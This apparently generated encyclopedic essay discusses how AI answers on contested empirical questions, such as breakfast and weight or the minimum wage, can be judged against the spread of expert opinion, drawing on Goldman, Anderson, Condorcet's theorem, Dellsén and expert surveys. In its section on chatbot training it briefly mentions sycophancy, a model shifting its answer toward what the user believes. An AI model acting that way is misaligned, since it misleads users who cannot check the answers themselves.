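# Expert consensus and expert disagreement as the standard for AI answers to contested empirical questions

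## What it means to judge an AI answer by expert opinion

People ask chatbots about diet, economic policy and unsettled science, and often cannot check the answers. Judging such an answer by expert opinion means comparing what it says specialists think, including how much they disagree, with what they actually think. The idea draws heavily on science journalism, where reporters have long had to describe disputes that neither they nor their readers could settle.

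In an invented example, 100 nutrition researchers each say whether skipping breakfast makes adults gain weight. Sixty accept the claim, 25 are unsure and 15 reject it. A group of experts who each record their answers to set questions is called an expert panel. The shares of 60%, 25% and 15% are the spread of expert opinion on the claim, and the most common answer, "accept", is the modal answer. Suppose three people then ask a chatbot what experts think about breakfast and weight, and each gets a different reply.

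One reply, "Experts are evenly split," is an example of false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparably supported when experts or evidence strongly favour one. Among the researchers who took a side, supporters outnumber opponents sixty to fifteen, or four to one. This is a mild case. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of the ways news writing can mislead, uses a more extreme example, the false claim that Barack Obama was not born in Hawaii. It attributes false balance to journalists' habit of giving both sides of a debate so that readers can make up their own minds, which they then carry over from opinions to checkable facts. Chatbots could make the same mistake for a different reason. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes the worry that a model will retreat to false balance as soon as a user voices doubt about an established finding, though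 the models in its own tests, mostly on climate change, did not.

Another reply reads "Experts agree." This is overstated consensus, the reporting of more agreement among experts than there is, because 40 of the 100 do not accept the claim. The chatbot's developer could argue that 60 in 100 is a consensus on the loosest definition. The Journalist's Resource, a site that advises reporters on using research, notes that "consensus" has no set threshold and can mean 99% of scientists, a supermajority or a bare majority. But few people who hear "experts agree" will picture 40 out of 100 researchers not accepting the claim, and the site advises reporters to give numbers when they are available.

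The last reply follows that advice: "About 60 in 100 researchers accept this, 25 are unsure and 15 reject it." It is a faithful report, meaning that its account of who thinks what, and in what proportion, matches the spread of expert opinion. Many replies fall slightly short of this. "Most researchers accept it, though some disagree" gets the majority view right but leaves out the 25 who are unsure, and "most" could mean 51 in 100 or 95. "Of those who have taken a side, 80% accept it" is arithmetically correct but makes opinion seem more settled than it was in the panel. How much to mark down each reply depends on scoring rules, which need their own mathematical treatment.

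The 60 is the number of researchers in 100 who accept the claim, but it is also easy to misread as a 60% chance that the claim is true. All 60 might be nearly certain, or they might all lean only slightly towards the claim, and a count of "accept", "unsure" and "reject" would be the same in both cases.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

A contested empirical question is one about how the world is, not about values, on which informed people give different answers. Whether skipping breakfast makes adults gain weight is an example. Many of the questions people ask chatbots mix empirical questions with questions about values. The answer to "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" depends on both what would happen to jobs and incomes and whether the gains to some people justify the losses to others.

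There is a large body of research on the factual part. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an interactive tool by the agency that analyses budgets and legislation for the US Congress, lets a user pick a new minimum between $12 and $17 an hour and see the projected effects. In general, according to the agency, most low-wage workers would earn more, some families would leave poverty, and other low-wage workers would lose their jobs. The agency gives a range that it estimates has a two-thirds chance of containing the real effect. It also warns that research findings on employment vary widely, with many studies showing little or no effect and many others showing substantial losses. A reader could accept every figure in the tool and still not know whether to support the increase, because the figures don't settle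 how many pay rises make up for one lost job.

In a poll on the minimum wage, the University of Chicago's Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets partly separated the empirical question from the value judgement. It asked its panel of prominent economists whether a federal minimum of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment, and 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. "Economists are evenly split" would have been close to a faithful report of that result. The centre also asked whether the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits for workers who could find jobs, to make the increase a desirable policy. On that question, 47% agreed and 11% disagreed. Austan Goolsbee, a member of the panel, commented on the second question, "Depends what your social welfare function looks like". A social welfare function is an economist's rule for adding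 up gains and losses that fall on different people, and choosing one is a choice of values. Economists have no special authority over that choice, so a chatbot that merged the two results into "economists favour a higher minimum wage" would be passing on their values along with their expertise.

The factual part of a question can seldom be separated cleanly from the rest. Two of the panel's economists, David Cutler and Richard Schmalensee, hesitated over the word "noticeably" in the factual question because they expected some effect but doubted that it would be big enough to be noticeable. Some apparent disagreement about the world is really about where a vague word begins to apply. Still, the standard of faithful reporting makes sense only for the factual part, once somebody has separated it out.

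### Truth, evidence and opinion

The person asking about breakfast wants a true answer, but nobody can yet check whether the answer they get is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a long proposal for rules on what AI systems may assert, calls a system truthful if its statements match the world and honest if its statements match its own beliefs. Evans and colleagues prefer to check truthfulness, because nobody then has to work out what a machine "believes". For a question with a known answer, this is plainly the right test. Where answers come to light later, a system can also be judged on calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it turns out to be right: about 70% of the claims to which a chatbot gave 70% should prove true. Evans and colleagues recognise that some answers are hard to check. One of their examples is the effect of minimum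 wage laws on unemployment, where people can be confident of contradictory answers without either side making any obvious error.

An alternative to judging by expert opinion is the weight-of-evidence standard, which judges an answer by how well it follows the evidence, whatever experts say. An answer can meet this standard without being true. For example, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tests AI systems that check scientific claims against the literature, and its verdict "refute" means only that the evidence doesn't warrant accepting a claim. The verdict covers both claims that the literature contradicts and claims that lack real support, so a claim judged "refute" today can turn out to be true. Applying the standard requires the competence to weigh the studies, which the person asking about breakfast lacks.

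The term "weight of evidence" causes some confusion because journalism scholars use it more broadly. In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, Sharon Dunwoody asked reporters to find out where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies and report that, instead of deciding for themselves what is true. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies on audience perceptions* uses the term for showing readers how experts are distributed across competing claims, which is close to faithfully reporting expert opinion. The evidence and expert opinion seldom support different conclusions when a reporter is covering a story, but they can when someone is judging an AI answer.

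Suppose a large, careful trial came out last month, after the panel voted, and found that skipping breakfast had no effect on weight. "Most researchers accept the claim: 60 in 100, with 25 unsure and 15 against" would still be an accurate report of the vote, but "probably not" would now be the better answer by the weight of evidence. The trial doesn't change whether skipping breakfast affects weight, and it might be wrong. An answer that gave the panel's numbers, their date and the new trial would satisfy both standards, though it would be longer.

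Of the three, a report of opinion is the furthest from what the asker wanted, but one reason to accept it is that somebody can check it now. An examiner can mark "60 accept, 25 unsure, 15 reject" from the panel's record without having a view about breakfast. Evans and colleagues see the same advantage in their minimum wage example. An AI system that could not settle the question could still report every survey of what economists think about it, and each report would be straightforward to verify. They compare such a system to a knowledgeable journalist whom anyone can question. They acknowledge that a system could choose its surveys selectively, and they count on follow-up questions to reduce the damage.

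One reason to judge AI answers by expert opinion is that many people asking cannot assess the evidence themselves. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a mathematical study of what happens when people consult several AI systems at once, notes that people are moving from human experts to AI advisers, especially on questions they cannot reliably assess. Such people can do little with trial data, but they can use an account of how researchers divide. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* calls news of expert disagreement higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good the evidence is, and argues that on specialised matters it may be the only such evidence a lay audience gets. A false report of disagreement is therefore harmful, because a reader who hears that experts are "evenly split" can reasonably conclude that the evidence is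 balanced.

An answer can report expert opinion accurately and still be false, because experts can be wrong. Dunwoody (2014) warns reporters in *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism* that reporting a claim accurately does not make it true. The spread of expert opinion may also be a poor guide if it reflects manufactured consensus (apparent agreement produced by pressure, selection, repetition or invention rather than independent judgement) or manufactured doubt (apparent disagreement that somebody produced on purpose where experts largely agree). Whether to defer to the spread despite these objections is a philosophical question. The standard lets a chatbot disagree with the majority view, as long as it reports that view accurately. Evans and colleagues would even let an AI system suggest that the Earth is flat, provided that it did so without confidence and added that almost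 every scientist disagrees.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

The way developers build chatbots does not guarantee that a chatbot will report expert opinion faithfully. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers give the model a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet, and have it repeatedly predict the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are close to random at first. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and in time the model predicts "right", "around" and "back" as likely endings. According to OpenAI, the model keeps only the adjusted numbers, not copies of the sentences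 it trained on.

A model therefore has no file of the breakfast panel's votes. If many pages reported the vote, the model may well reproduce it. Otherwise its output depends on how people in general write about breakfast. Text volume, the amount of text that asserts a claim, may have little to do with how the panel voted. A diet website can publish more words on breakfast in a week than a researcher does in a career. OpenAI also states that it does not deliberately collect text from sites it knows are behind paywalls, as many scientific journals are, although it gets some material through agreements with partners.

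After pretraining alone, a model usually continues text instead of answering questions. OpenAI (2023) reports that its GPT-4 model at this stage, asked to write a story about a princess, would usually just extend the request, for instance with "who loves horses". The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a primer for lay readers, gives two versions of one small model the same message from someone overwhelmed with work. The version that has had only pretraining continues the message. The other has also had post-training, which shapes how a model answers. In post-training, people write sample answers and rate the model's answers, and developers train the model further on the samples and ratings.

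Those ratings matter a great deal for disputed questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes training on human preferences from training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where developers can verify whether an answer is correct. Developers can't verify answers to the breakfast question this way, so they rely on preferences. A rater who knows no nutrition may prefer a confident or diplomatic answer whether or not it reflects the 60, 25 and 15 split. Preferences may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to believe. A recorded spread of opinion would give developers something to check such answers against, which is part of its appeal to researchers who train models.

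Many chatbots use retrieval: before answering, the system fetches documents, often from the web, and gives them to the model to use in writing its reply. Retrieval could bring in the breakfast survey, but it could just as easily bring in a worse source, and the answer would read as fluently either way. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a customised version of ChatGPT a collection of fringe scientific writing, and raises the concern that the resulting answers mislead while looking knowledgeable.

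Several next words are usually plausible, and a chatbot picks among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions, as OpenAI notes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows why asking 100 times and counting the answers would still be a misleading poll. The researchers had a model answer opinion-survey questions in the role of various described people, 50 times for each pairing of person and question. In 57 of 100 pairings, it gave the same answer all 50 times. In a separate test, they gave the model target proportions to reproduce across repeated answers, and on every target that called for a mixture, it still gave one answer in over 94% of tries. On this evidence, a chatbot that could correctly state the breakfast panel's split of 60, 25 and 15 might still reply "accept" nearly every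 time it was asked.

Asking several different chatbots is a better idea, but it is still not the same as asking a panel of nutrition researchers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* finds that, on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, adding advisers makes disagreement among them more frequent even as the majority answer becomes more reliable. Someone who asks five chatbots about breakfast and gets a four-to-one split has learned how those chatbots answer, but the split would be no surprise even if every nutrition researcher agreed.

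## Arguments for and against relying on the spread of expert opinion

An accurate report that 60 of 100 researchers accept a claim helps a non-specialist only if agreement among experts is a reason to believe the claim. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through a narrower problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a novice listening to two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. Unlike a researcher in the field, the novice has no trustworthy views of her own to test the speakers against, and she has no time to become an expert before choosing whom to believe.

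The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. Goldman disagreed, arguing that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think those reasons are good.

Goldman listed five sources of evidence that a novice might use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. One is the experts' arguments. The novice will be unable to judge most of the premises but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, which Goldman considers a fair but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He is warier of quickness and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too. The other sources include how many other experts agree with each side, how qualified judges rate the two experts (including through degrees and accreditations), and whether either expert has an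 interest in the answer.

The last of the five, the experts' track records, may be the best. Goldman argues that a novice who can't judge experts' current answers may still be able to judge their past ones, because some claims become easy to check with time. Hardly anyone can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Somebody who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the novice doesn't.

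The spread of expert opinion is only one of these sources, but it may be the most useful one on breakfast and weight, because few claims in nutrition are ever settled by an observation that anyone can make.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about ordinary people. She argues that somebody with a high-school education and web access can usually work out whom to trust without judging the science. Her scale of expertise has eight steps, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and then the leaders of the field. The weight a layperson should give to testimony rises most steeply over the last three steps. She also looks for signs that a scientist is dishonest, such as conflicts of interest or cherry-picked data, or refuses to be accountable to other scientists. In one of her examples, an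 opponent of evolution claims that there are no fossils of transitional species. When a palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, the opponent repeats the claim, and even a reader who knows nothing about whales can see that this is not a reply.

Anderson's layperson next checks whether the trustworthy experts agree, using literature reviews, surveys of experts and statements from bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. The layperson should accept the experts' view if nearly all of them agree, and suspend judgement if a consensus has not yet formed.

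That advice is awkward for the breakfast panel. A split of 60, 25 and 15 is not a consensus in Anderson's sense, but the person asking has to decide whether to eat breakfast tomorrow, and knowing that supporters outnumber opponents four to one is more useful than being told to wait. A chatbot that gives the numbers lets the reader either follow Anderson's advice or side with the majority, while the answer "there is no consensus yet" omits which side most of the panel favors.

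### How much each extra expert adds

Suppose 11 experts independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which happens about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for any one expert. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes among independent and competent judges.

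If ten of the experts copy the first, the vote is always 11 to 0, and it is right 70% of the time. Many real cases fall between full independence and complete copying. If the 11 belong to three schools of four, four and three members, and each member repeats the view of their school's leader, the majority is right about 78% of the time.

The size of a majority can therefore be misleading. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before anyone votes, and each expert is right 70% of the time. If 11 experts vote independently and split seven to four in favor, the claim is about 93% likely to be true. If they vote 11 to 0 but ten of them copied the first, it is only 70% likely. A chatbot could report both votes accurately, and most readers would still find the second more convincing.

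Goldman makes the point in general form with Bayes's rule, which updates the odds on a claim by multiplying them by how much likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For two experts, X and Y, who both accept the claim, the rule gives:

new odds = old odds × [P(X accepts, if true) ÷ P(X accepts, if false)] × [P(Y accepts once X has, if true) ÷ P(Y accepts once X has, if false)]

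The last bracket is what Y's agreement adds. If Y is independent and right 70% of the time, the bracket equals 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. If Y follows X blindly, it equals 1 and the odds do not change. It also equals 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time but is equally likely to do so whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence when Y has some chance of catching X's mistakes, either by running a separate experiment or by critically checking X's reasons.

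It follows that a small group can outweigh a large one. If an expert and nine followers accept a claim, two independent experts reject it, and each of the 12 is right 70% of the time, the claim is only 30% likely to be true. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

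The breakfast panel shows how unrealistic it is to assume full independence. If its 75 researchers judged independently and each was right 70% of the time, a split of 60 to 15 for the claim would make the odds in its favour more than ten thousand trillion to one. Even at 55%, the odds would be about 8,000 to one. Nobody thinks the question is that settled, so the 75 votes must be worth far fewer than 75 independent judgements, but the count doesn't show how many fewer.

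### Whether copied opinions are worthless

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by how many experts hold each view is often a bad idea. But he rejects the general principle that experts' agreement adds no support unless their opinions are independent, which he calls the non-independence principle. He thinks Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples that make it look obvious, such as a guru's disciples and people who pass on a rumour, are unconvincing.

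Copied opinions do sometimes seem to carry information. Imagine students who watch two rival teachers for a year, choose one, and from then on repeat whatever that teacher believes. Each student has a 60% chance of choosing the more reliable teacher. If nine students choose the first teacher and one chooses the second, the odds are about 26 to one that the first is more reliable. Goldman could answer that the students, though blind followers now, made partly independent judgements when they chose, so his principle survives if one counts choices instead of opinions. That seems logically right, but it limits the principle's use in practice, because a novice who sees only the opinions can't tell followers who chose their teacher well from followers who inherited one.

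Goldman also considered the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people may assume experts are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. He thought this too generous, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. Goldman is probably closer to the truth for most expert panels, since researchers on a panel have usually read the same papers.

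Miller (2013) raises a different objection in *When is consensus knowledge based?* Critical discussion makes experts depend on one another, yet people generally think it improves their conclusions, which is why committees meet to draft joint statements. Goldman's account can accommodate this, since an expert who has examined a colleague's reasons and could have rejected them still counts as partly independent. Miller's point about the division of labour is harder to accommodate. In a large collaboration, each member takes most of the results on trust, so the members' views depend heavily on one another, but the group may know far more than the same people would working alone.

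### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller therefore asks more broadly what best explains the agreement. Researchers might agree because they have found something out, but they might also agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because they have decided to present a united front, as American geneticists did on radiation safety in 1956. Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each a matter of degree.

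- The experts share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they agree about the same thing. Miller calls this social calibration.
- Several different lines of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence.
- The group is socially diverse, with members who differ in background, employer, funding and outlook.

Miller argues for the third condition with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, and both population studies and laboratory work on smoke support this conclusion. You then discover that tobacco companies paid for all the research. The evidence has not changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of why the scientists agree.

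A panel's vote doesn't show any of this directly. Sixty acceptances could rest on trials, animal studies and population surveys that all point the same way, or on a single famous trial. Miller also means something different by consensus from what a panel measures. For him, a scientific community has a consensus when its members jointly accept a claim as the group's position and reason from it, even if some privately doubt it. A poll adds up private opinions. The two can differ, so "the professional body endorses this" and "80% of its members believe this" are separate claims, and a chatbot that swapped one for the other would misrepresent its source even if both were true.

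### How dissent can strengthen the case

Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* (2021) that a large majority of experts with a few dissenters can be stronger evidence for a theory than complete agreement. He argues that the natural assumption that more acceptance is better for a theory often fails when nearly all experts already accept it.

In Dellsén's example, a layperson already knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. The other 49 normally judge for themselves, and each is right 90% of the time. The layperson also allows a 1% chance of groupthink, in which practically all of the 49 follow the majority without looking at the evidence. On these assumptions, the theory is best supported when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 do, it is about as well supported as if 86 did.

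The reason is that independent experts are rarely unanimous. If 49 people are each right 90% of the time, they will all accept a true theory only about 0.6% of the time. Suppose there is a 1% chance of groupthink, and that groupthink produces a unanimous vote half the time. That adds another 0.5%. A unanimous vote for a true theory is therefore nearly as likely to have come from groupthink as from 49 separate judgements, and groupthink would have produced the same vote for a false theory. Exactly 44 acceptances come up about 18% of the time when the experts judge a true theory for themselves.

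The strength of Dellsén's argument that a little dissent can make a consensus more credible depends on how much groupthink one suspects. If one suspects none, agreement among 100 of 100 experts is stronger evidence than agreement among 95. Dellsén excludes cases such as the shape of the Earth, where nobody has reason to think that scientists might be mistaken. Dissent from outside the field's own debates, such as dissent paid for by an industry, is also no sign that the other experts thought for themselves. Within those limits, the argument gives a reason for chatbots to report near-unanimous agreement exactly. Dellsén cites a study of climate research in which 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming, 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% were uncertain. Rounding that up to "all climate scientists agree" is a small inaccuracy that, on this view, may also weaken the case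 for believing them.

Dellsén had earlier argued, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018), that disagreement on other questions in a field can support the field's consensus. People who distrust climate science sometimes cite disputes between climate scientists over whether warming had paused, but such disputes can be evidence in the consensus's favor. A group that accepts theories on thin evidence will tend to agree about more things than a group that demands strong evidence. If demanding groups disagree on side questions 80% of the time and undemanding ones 40% of the time, then finding such disagreement doubles the odds that the field's shared view is justified. Dellsén claims only that the experts have good evidence for the theory, not that the theory is true. The argument also works only for questions within the same field, so physicists' disagreements about God do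 not support their physics.

### Objections to the standard

Whole fields have sometimes been wrong. For about 30 years doctors largely agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was a bacterium. Even experts who judge independently can mostly be wrong if the available evidence misleads them all. If 11 experts judge a question independently and each has only a 30% chance of being right, their majority is right about 8% of the time, and adding more experts lowers that chance further. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* questions whether experts deserve special weight at all, citing evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly better than novices' or than chance, and that they are prone to much the same biases as novices.

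If Mizrahi were right about every field, an expert panel would be no more reliable than a poll of the public. The best answer to him is Goldman's appeal to experts' track records. Doctors choose medicines that work from among tens of thousands, and engineers found one of the very few sequences of steps that would land a spacecraft on the Moon, which they could not have done by guessing. The record varies from field to field, and so does the case for deferring to a panel. The asker also has to compare the panel with the alternatives, which for most people are a hunch or a website. A faithful report of expert opinion at least includes the minority view. When most doctors blamed acid for stomach ulcers, an answer that mentioned the few who suspected bacteria would have been more useful than "experts agree".

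A more awkward problem is that the choice of experts can largely determine the answer. If 200 family doctors joined the breakfast panel and 90% of them accepted the claim, support would rise from 60% to 80% without any researcher changing her mind. Choosing experts by their credentials does not entirely solve this. As Goldman notes, established authorities certify trainees who have mastered what the authorities consider fundamental, so a degree is partly evidence of agreement with the people who awarded it. A field that certifies its own members will look more united than one that does not, whether or not its claims are sound.

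Anderson's scale helps because anyone can apply it without knowing which answer it will favour. Panel organisers can also choose the members before asking the question, and a chatbot can name the groups it is reporting on, as in "60% of nutrition researchers and 90% of family doctors accept this". The choice of groups still matters, but readers can see it. These measures don't settle disputes over which discipline has the relevant expertise, as when economists and epidemiologists both claim to know the effects of closing schools. In such cases, it is better to report the spread of opinion within each discipline than to combine them into one figure.

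Headcounts also leave out the reasons. "Sixty accept" could describe 60 people with one good argument or 60 people with 60 weak ones, and it gives the reader no argument to consider. Part of this is unavoidable, since the person asking can't assess the more technical reasons, and Goldman argued that such a person can have grounds for trusting experts without sharing the experts' own grounds. But almost anyone can understand "The supporters mostly cite surveys in which people report what they ate; the opponents cite trials," which also helps to show whether the votes are independent. Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, argues that laypeople can and should examine how experts reached their consensus, which they can't do from a percentage alone.

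Experts can share funding, training or politics, and a vote among them then counts the same influence many times. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A panel of researchers from the second group would look united. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. Economists who never speak to one another but all studied the same textbook are independent in the first sense but not the second. Wright argues that both kinds make a mistaken consensus less likely because they bring in more varied criticism.

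One reply is to break down the vote by possible influences, such as funding. If researchers with and without industry money accept a claim at similar rates, funding is a poor explanation of the result. If the rates differ, the two figures are more informative than the average. But a breakdown can only reveal influences that somebody thought to record, and Miller wants diverse groups partly because of the influences that nobody has thought of.

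### Reporting, assessing, or both

These objections make the rival weight-of-evidence standard look more attractive. Under it, an AI system would judge the studies themselves instead of counting expert opinions. Goldman's definitions help show how much more expertise this requires. He distinguishes primary questions in a field, such as whether skipping breakfast causes weight gain, from secondary questions about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. An expert in the weak sense knows only the answers to the secondary questions, while an expert in the strong sense also has many true answers to the primary ones. A chatbot needs only weak expertise to report expert opinion faithfully, but it needs strong expertise to offer its own verdict, and users cannot tell from a fluent answer which kind it has.

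If a model is better informed than the panel only because a trial came out after the vote, it can report both the vote and the trial. The case is harder when the model has read the same studies as the panel but weighs them better.

A model that is "better than the panel" may be more accurate than each expert or more accurate than their majority. A model that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than each of 11 experts who are right 70% of the time, but less accurate than their majority if the experts are independent. Suppose that the claim was a toss-up beforehand, the majority says yes, the model says no, and the model's errors are unrelated to the panel's. The claim is now about 75% likely to be true if the experts are independent. If ten of them copied the first, it is about 37% likely to be true, and the user should side with the model. So whether a well-informed model should overrule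 a panel depends on how independent the experts are, which neither the model nor the user may know. The assumption that the model's errors are unrelated to the panel's is also doubtful. A model that learned from a field's own writing may repeat the field's mistake, and its agreement would then not be further evidence that the field is right.

A user who gets one answer from the panel and another from the model is in the position of Goldman's novice, and can use his five sources of evidence to decide which to trust. The model will argue well, but polish was the sign Goldman trusted least, and a chatbot has it on every subject. Agreement from other chatbots may add little if they learned from similar text. Independent evaluators can rate the model, as qualified judges rate an expert. The company that sells the model may profit from answers that please users. The model could offer better evidence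 than most human experts through its track record, because evaluators can ask it thousands of questions and keep the results.

However, to judge whether to trust a model over most experts, a user needs to know how often the model was right when it disagreed with the majority, on questions that later evidence settled. If a model agrees with expert majorities on 90 questions out of 100, its accuracy on those 90 doesn't show whom to believe on the other ten. Settled questions on which the model disagreed with the majority are scarce for breakfast, minimum wages and many other topics, and success in a neighbouring field is only weak evidence. Without that record, a user who prefers the model's verdict to the panel's is trusting blindly in Hardwig's sense.

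This supports reporting expert opinion first, but not stopping there. A model that only relays the panel's view is, in Goldman's terms, a reflector. It can usefully report that view, but its agreement adds no evidence for it. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts, unlike laypeople, should judge the evidence for themselves, and in related work that doing so makes their consensus more reliable for the people who depend on it. If his argument about human experts also applies to AI systems that people consult in the same way, a system that can weigh evidence wastes that ability by always deferring. The same argument counts against a system whose verdicts everyone adopts. If the 11 experts all take their answer from one model that is right 80% of the time, the accuracy of their majority falls from 92% to 80%, even though each expert becomes more accurate.

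It is therefore best for the model to give both the spread of expert opinion and its own view, and to keep them separate. On breakfast, it could give the panel's numbers, then say that it leans against the claim because of the new trial, which the user can look up. One drawback is that some readers will remember only the model's view, because it comes last. This arrangement is weakest when the model weighs the evidence differently from the panel but can't point to anything the user could check. Until it has a record of being right in such cases, it should label that view as its own and give it less prominence than the panel's.

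## How expert opinion is measured

The hypothetical breakfast panel consisted of 100 nutrition researchers who all answered one clear question. Nobody has run such a panel for most of the questions people ask chatbots. The available evidence of expert opinion comes from small standing panels, surveys of whole professions, counts of published papers and committees that write joint assessments. A chatbot could quote any of these as "what experts think", although they measure different things.

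### Standing panels

The minimum wage poll came from a standing panel whose members answer new questions throughout the year. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, the centre regularly polls more than 80 economists in the United States and Europe. Older articles call this the IGM panel. Each member reads a short statement and picks an answer on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" through "uncertain" to "strongly disagree". Members then rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment.

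The Clark Center publishes a weighted and an unweighted version of each result, both defined in its *Methodology*. The unweighted percentages are shares of the whole panel, including members who had no opinion or did not answer. In the minimum wage poll, these members made up 10% of the panel, so the shares who agreed, disagreed and were uncertain add up to only 90%. Among those who chose a point on the scale, about 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain.

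The weighted version drops the people who did not answer and counts everyone else in proportion to their confidence, which can change the result considerably. Suppose that on a panel of 40, 20 members agree with a confidence of 4, eight disagree with a confidence of 8, eight are uncertain with a confidence of 4, and four don't answer. The unweighted result is 50% for and 20% against. Multiplying the number of members by their confidence gives 80 points for, 64 against and 32 uncertain, so the weighted result is 45% for and 36% against.

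Weighting votes by confidence helps if confident economists are right more often, but few of the questions ever get a settled answer to check this against. An analysis on a personal blog (pstblog, 2016) of 7,024 of the panel's votes found that economists reported more confidence when they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. They also reported more confidence in views further from the panel's median, though 25 votes accounted for most of that pattern. This weakly suggests that the weighted figures give forceful opinions extra influence.

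The centre has partly solved the problem with words like "noticeably" by using only two terms for the size of an effect since September 2022. An effect is "substantial" if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, and "measurable" if its direction is clear but experts might disagree about whether it is substantial. But answers on a scale of agreement still don't give numerical estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the centre asked its US panel whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Most members agreed on the direction of the effect on productivity but were unsure of its size, which a government or an investor would want to know.

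### Surveys of whole professions

A panel of 40 prominent economists may not share the views of the thousands of economists not on it. The alternative is to survey the whole profession, or a large sample of it, but many people won't reply.

The broadest surveys cover scientists of every kind. In 2015 the Pew Research Center compared the views of the US public with those of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society. Among the scientists, 88% thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. This shows how far the public is from scientists in general, but it is less useful for measuring what specialists think, because the 88% includes astronomers and engineers.

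Surveys of a single profession have a similar problem, since its members don't all know every question equally well. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 of them, or 23%, completed it. Most of the questions were not empirical, but the results show how much the reported percentages depend on the counting rules. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from somebody who has predicted your choice, 39% of about 1,070 respondents favoured taking both. That figure excludes people who skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough. As a share of everyone who completed the survey, it is 23%. Respondents could also endorse several answers. When asked for the most important aim of philosophy, 42% chose truth or knowledge, but only 18% chose that answer alone.

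Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, and his colleagues have tried to make such surveys larger and faster. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which academics at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed a ten-second survey to scientists at their own institution. It asked for their view of a single statement, that science had put the viral cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt". Of the 20,085 scientists contacted, 6,807 answered, a response rate of 33.9%. The rate was 25% for what the researchers call the leading survey on climate change and 7% for a recent one on research integrity. The project has since become C-SCOPE, a network that more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to join for 2024–27.

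Overall, 93.2% of the scientists agreed with the statement, which seems low for a well-established claim. Vickers and colleagues suggest several reasons that have little to do with Covid. Some scientists hold that nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt, and some enjoy being contrary. One explained that the virus only triggered the disease, which also had other causes, such as lifestyle. "Strongly disagree" was also the first option on the list, so a few people may have clicked it carelessly. Vickers and colleagues therefore propose treating the result as a baseline. If only about 93% agree on the cause of Covid, 92% agreement on another claim in a similar survey is no evidence of a serious dispute.

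One set of answers can produce four different agreement scores. Suppose that out of 100 scientists, 70 strongly agree, 20 agree, six are neutral, three disagree and one strongly disagrees. Agreement is 90% if the total includes neutral answers and 96% if it doesn't. If strong answers count double, agreement is 94% with neutral answers and 97% without them. Whether agreement reaches 95% therefore depends on the scoring rule.

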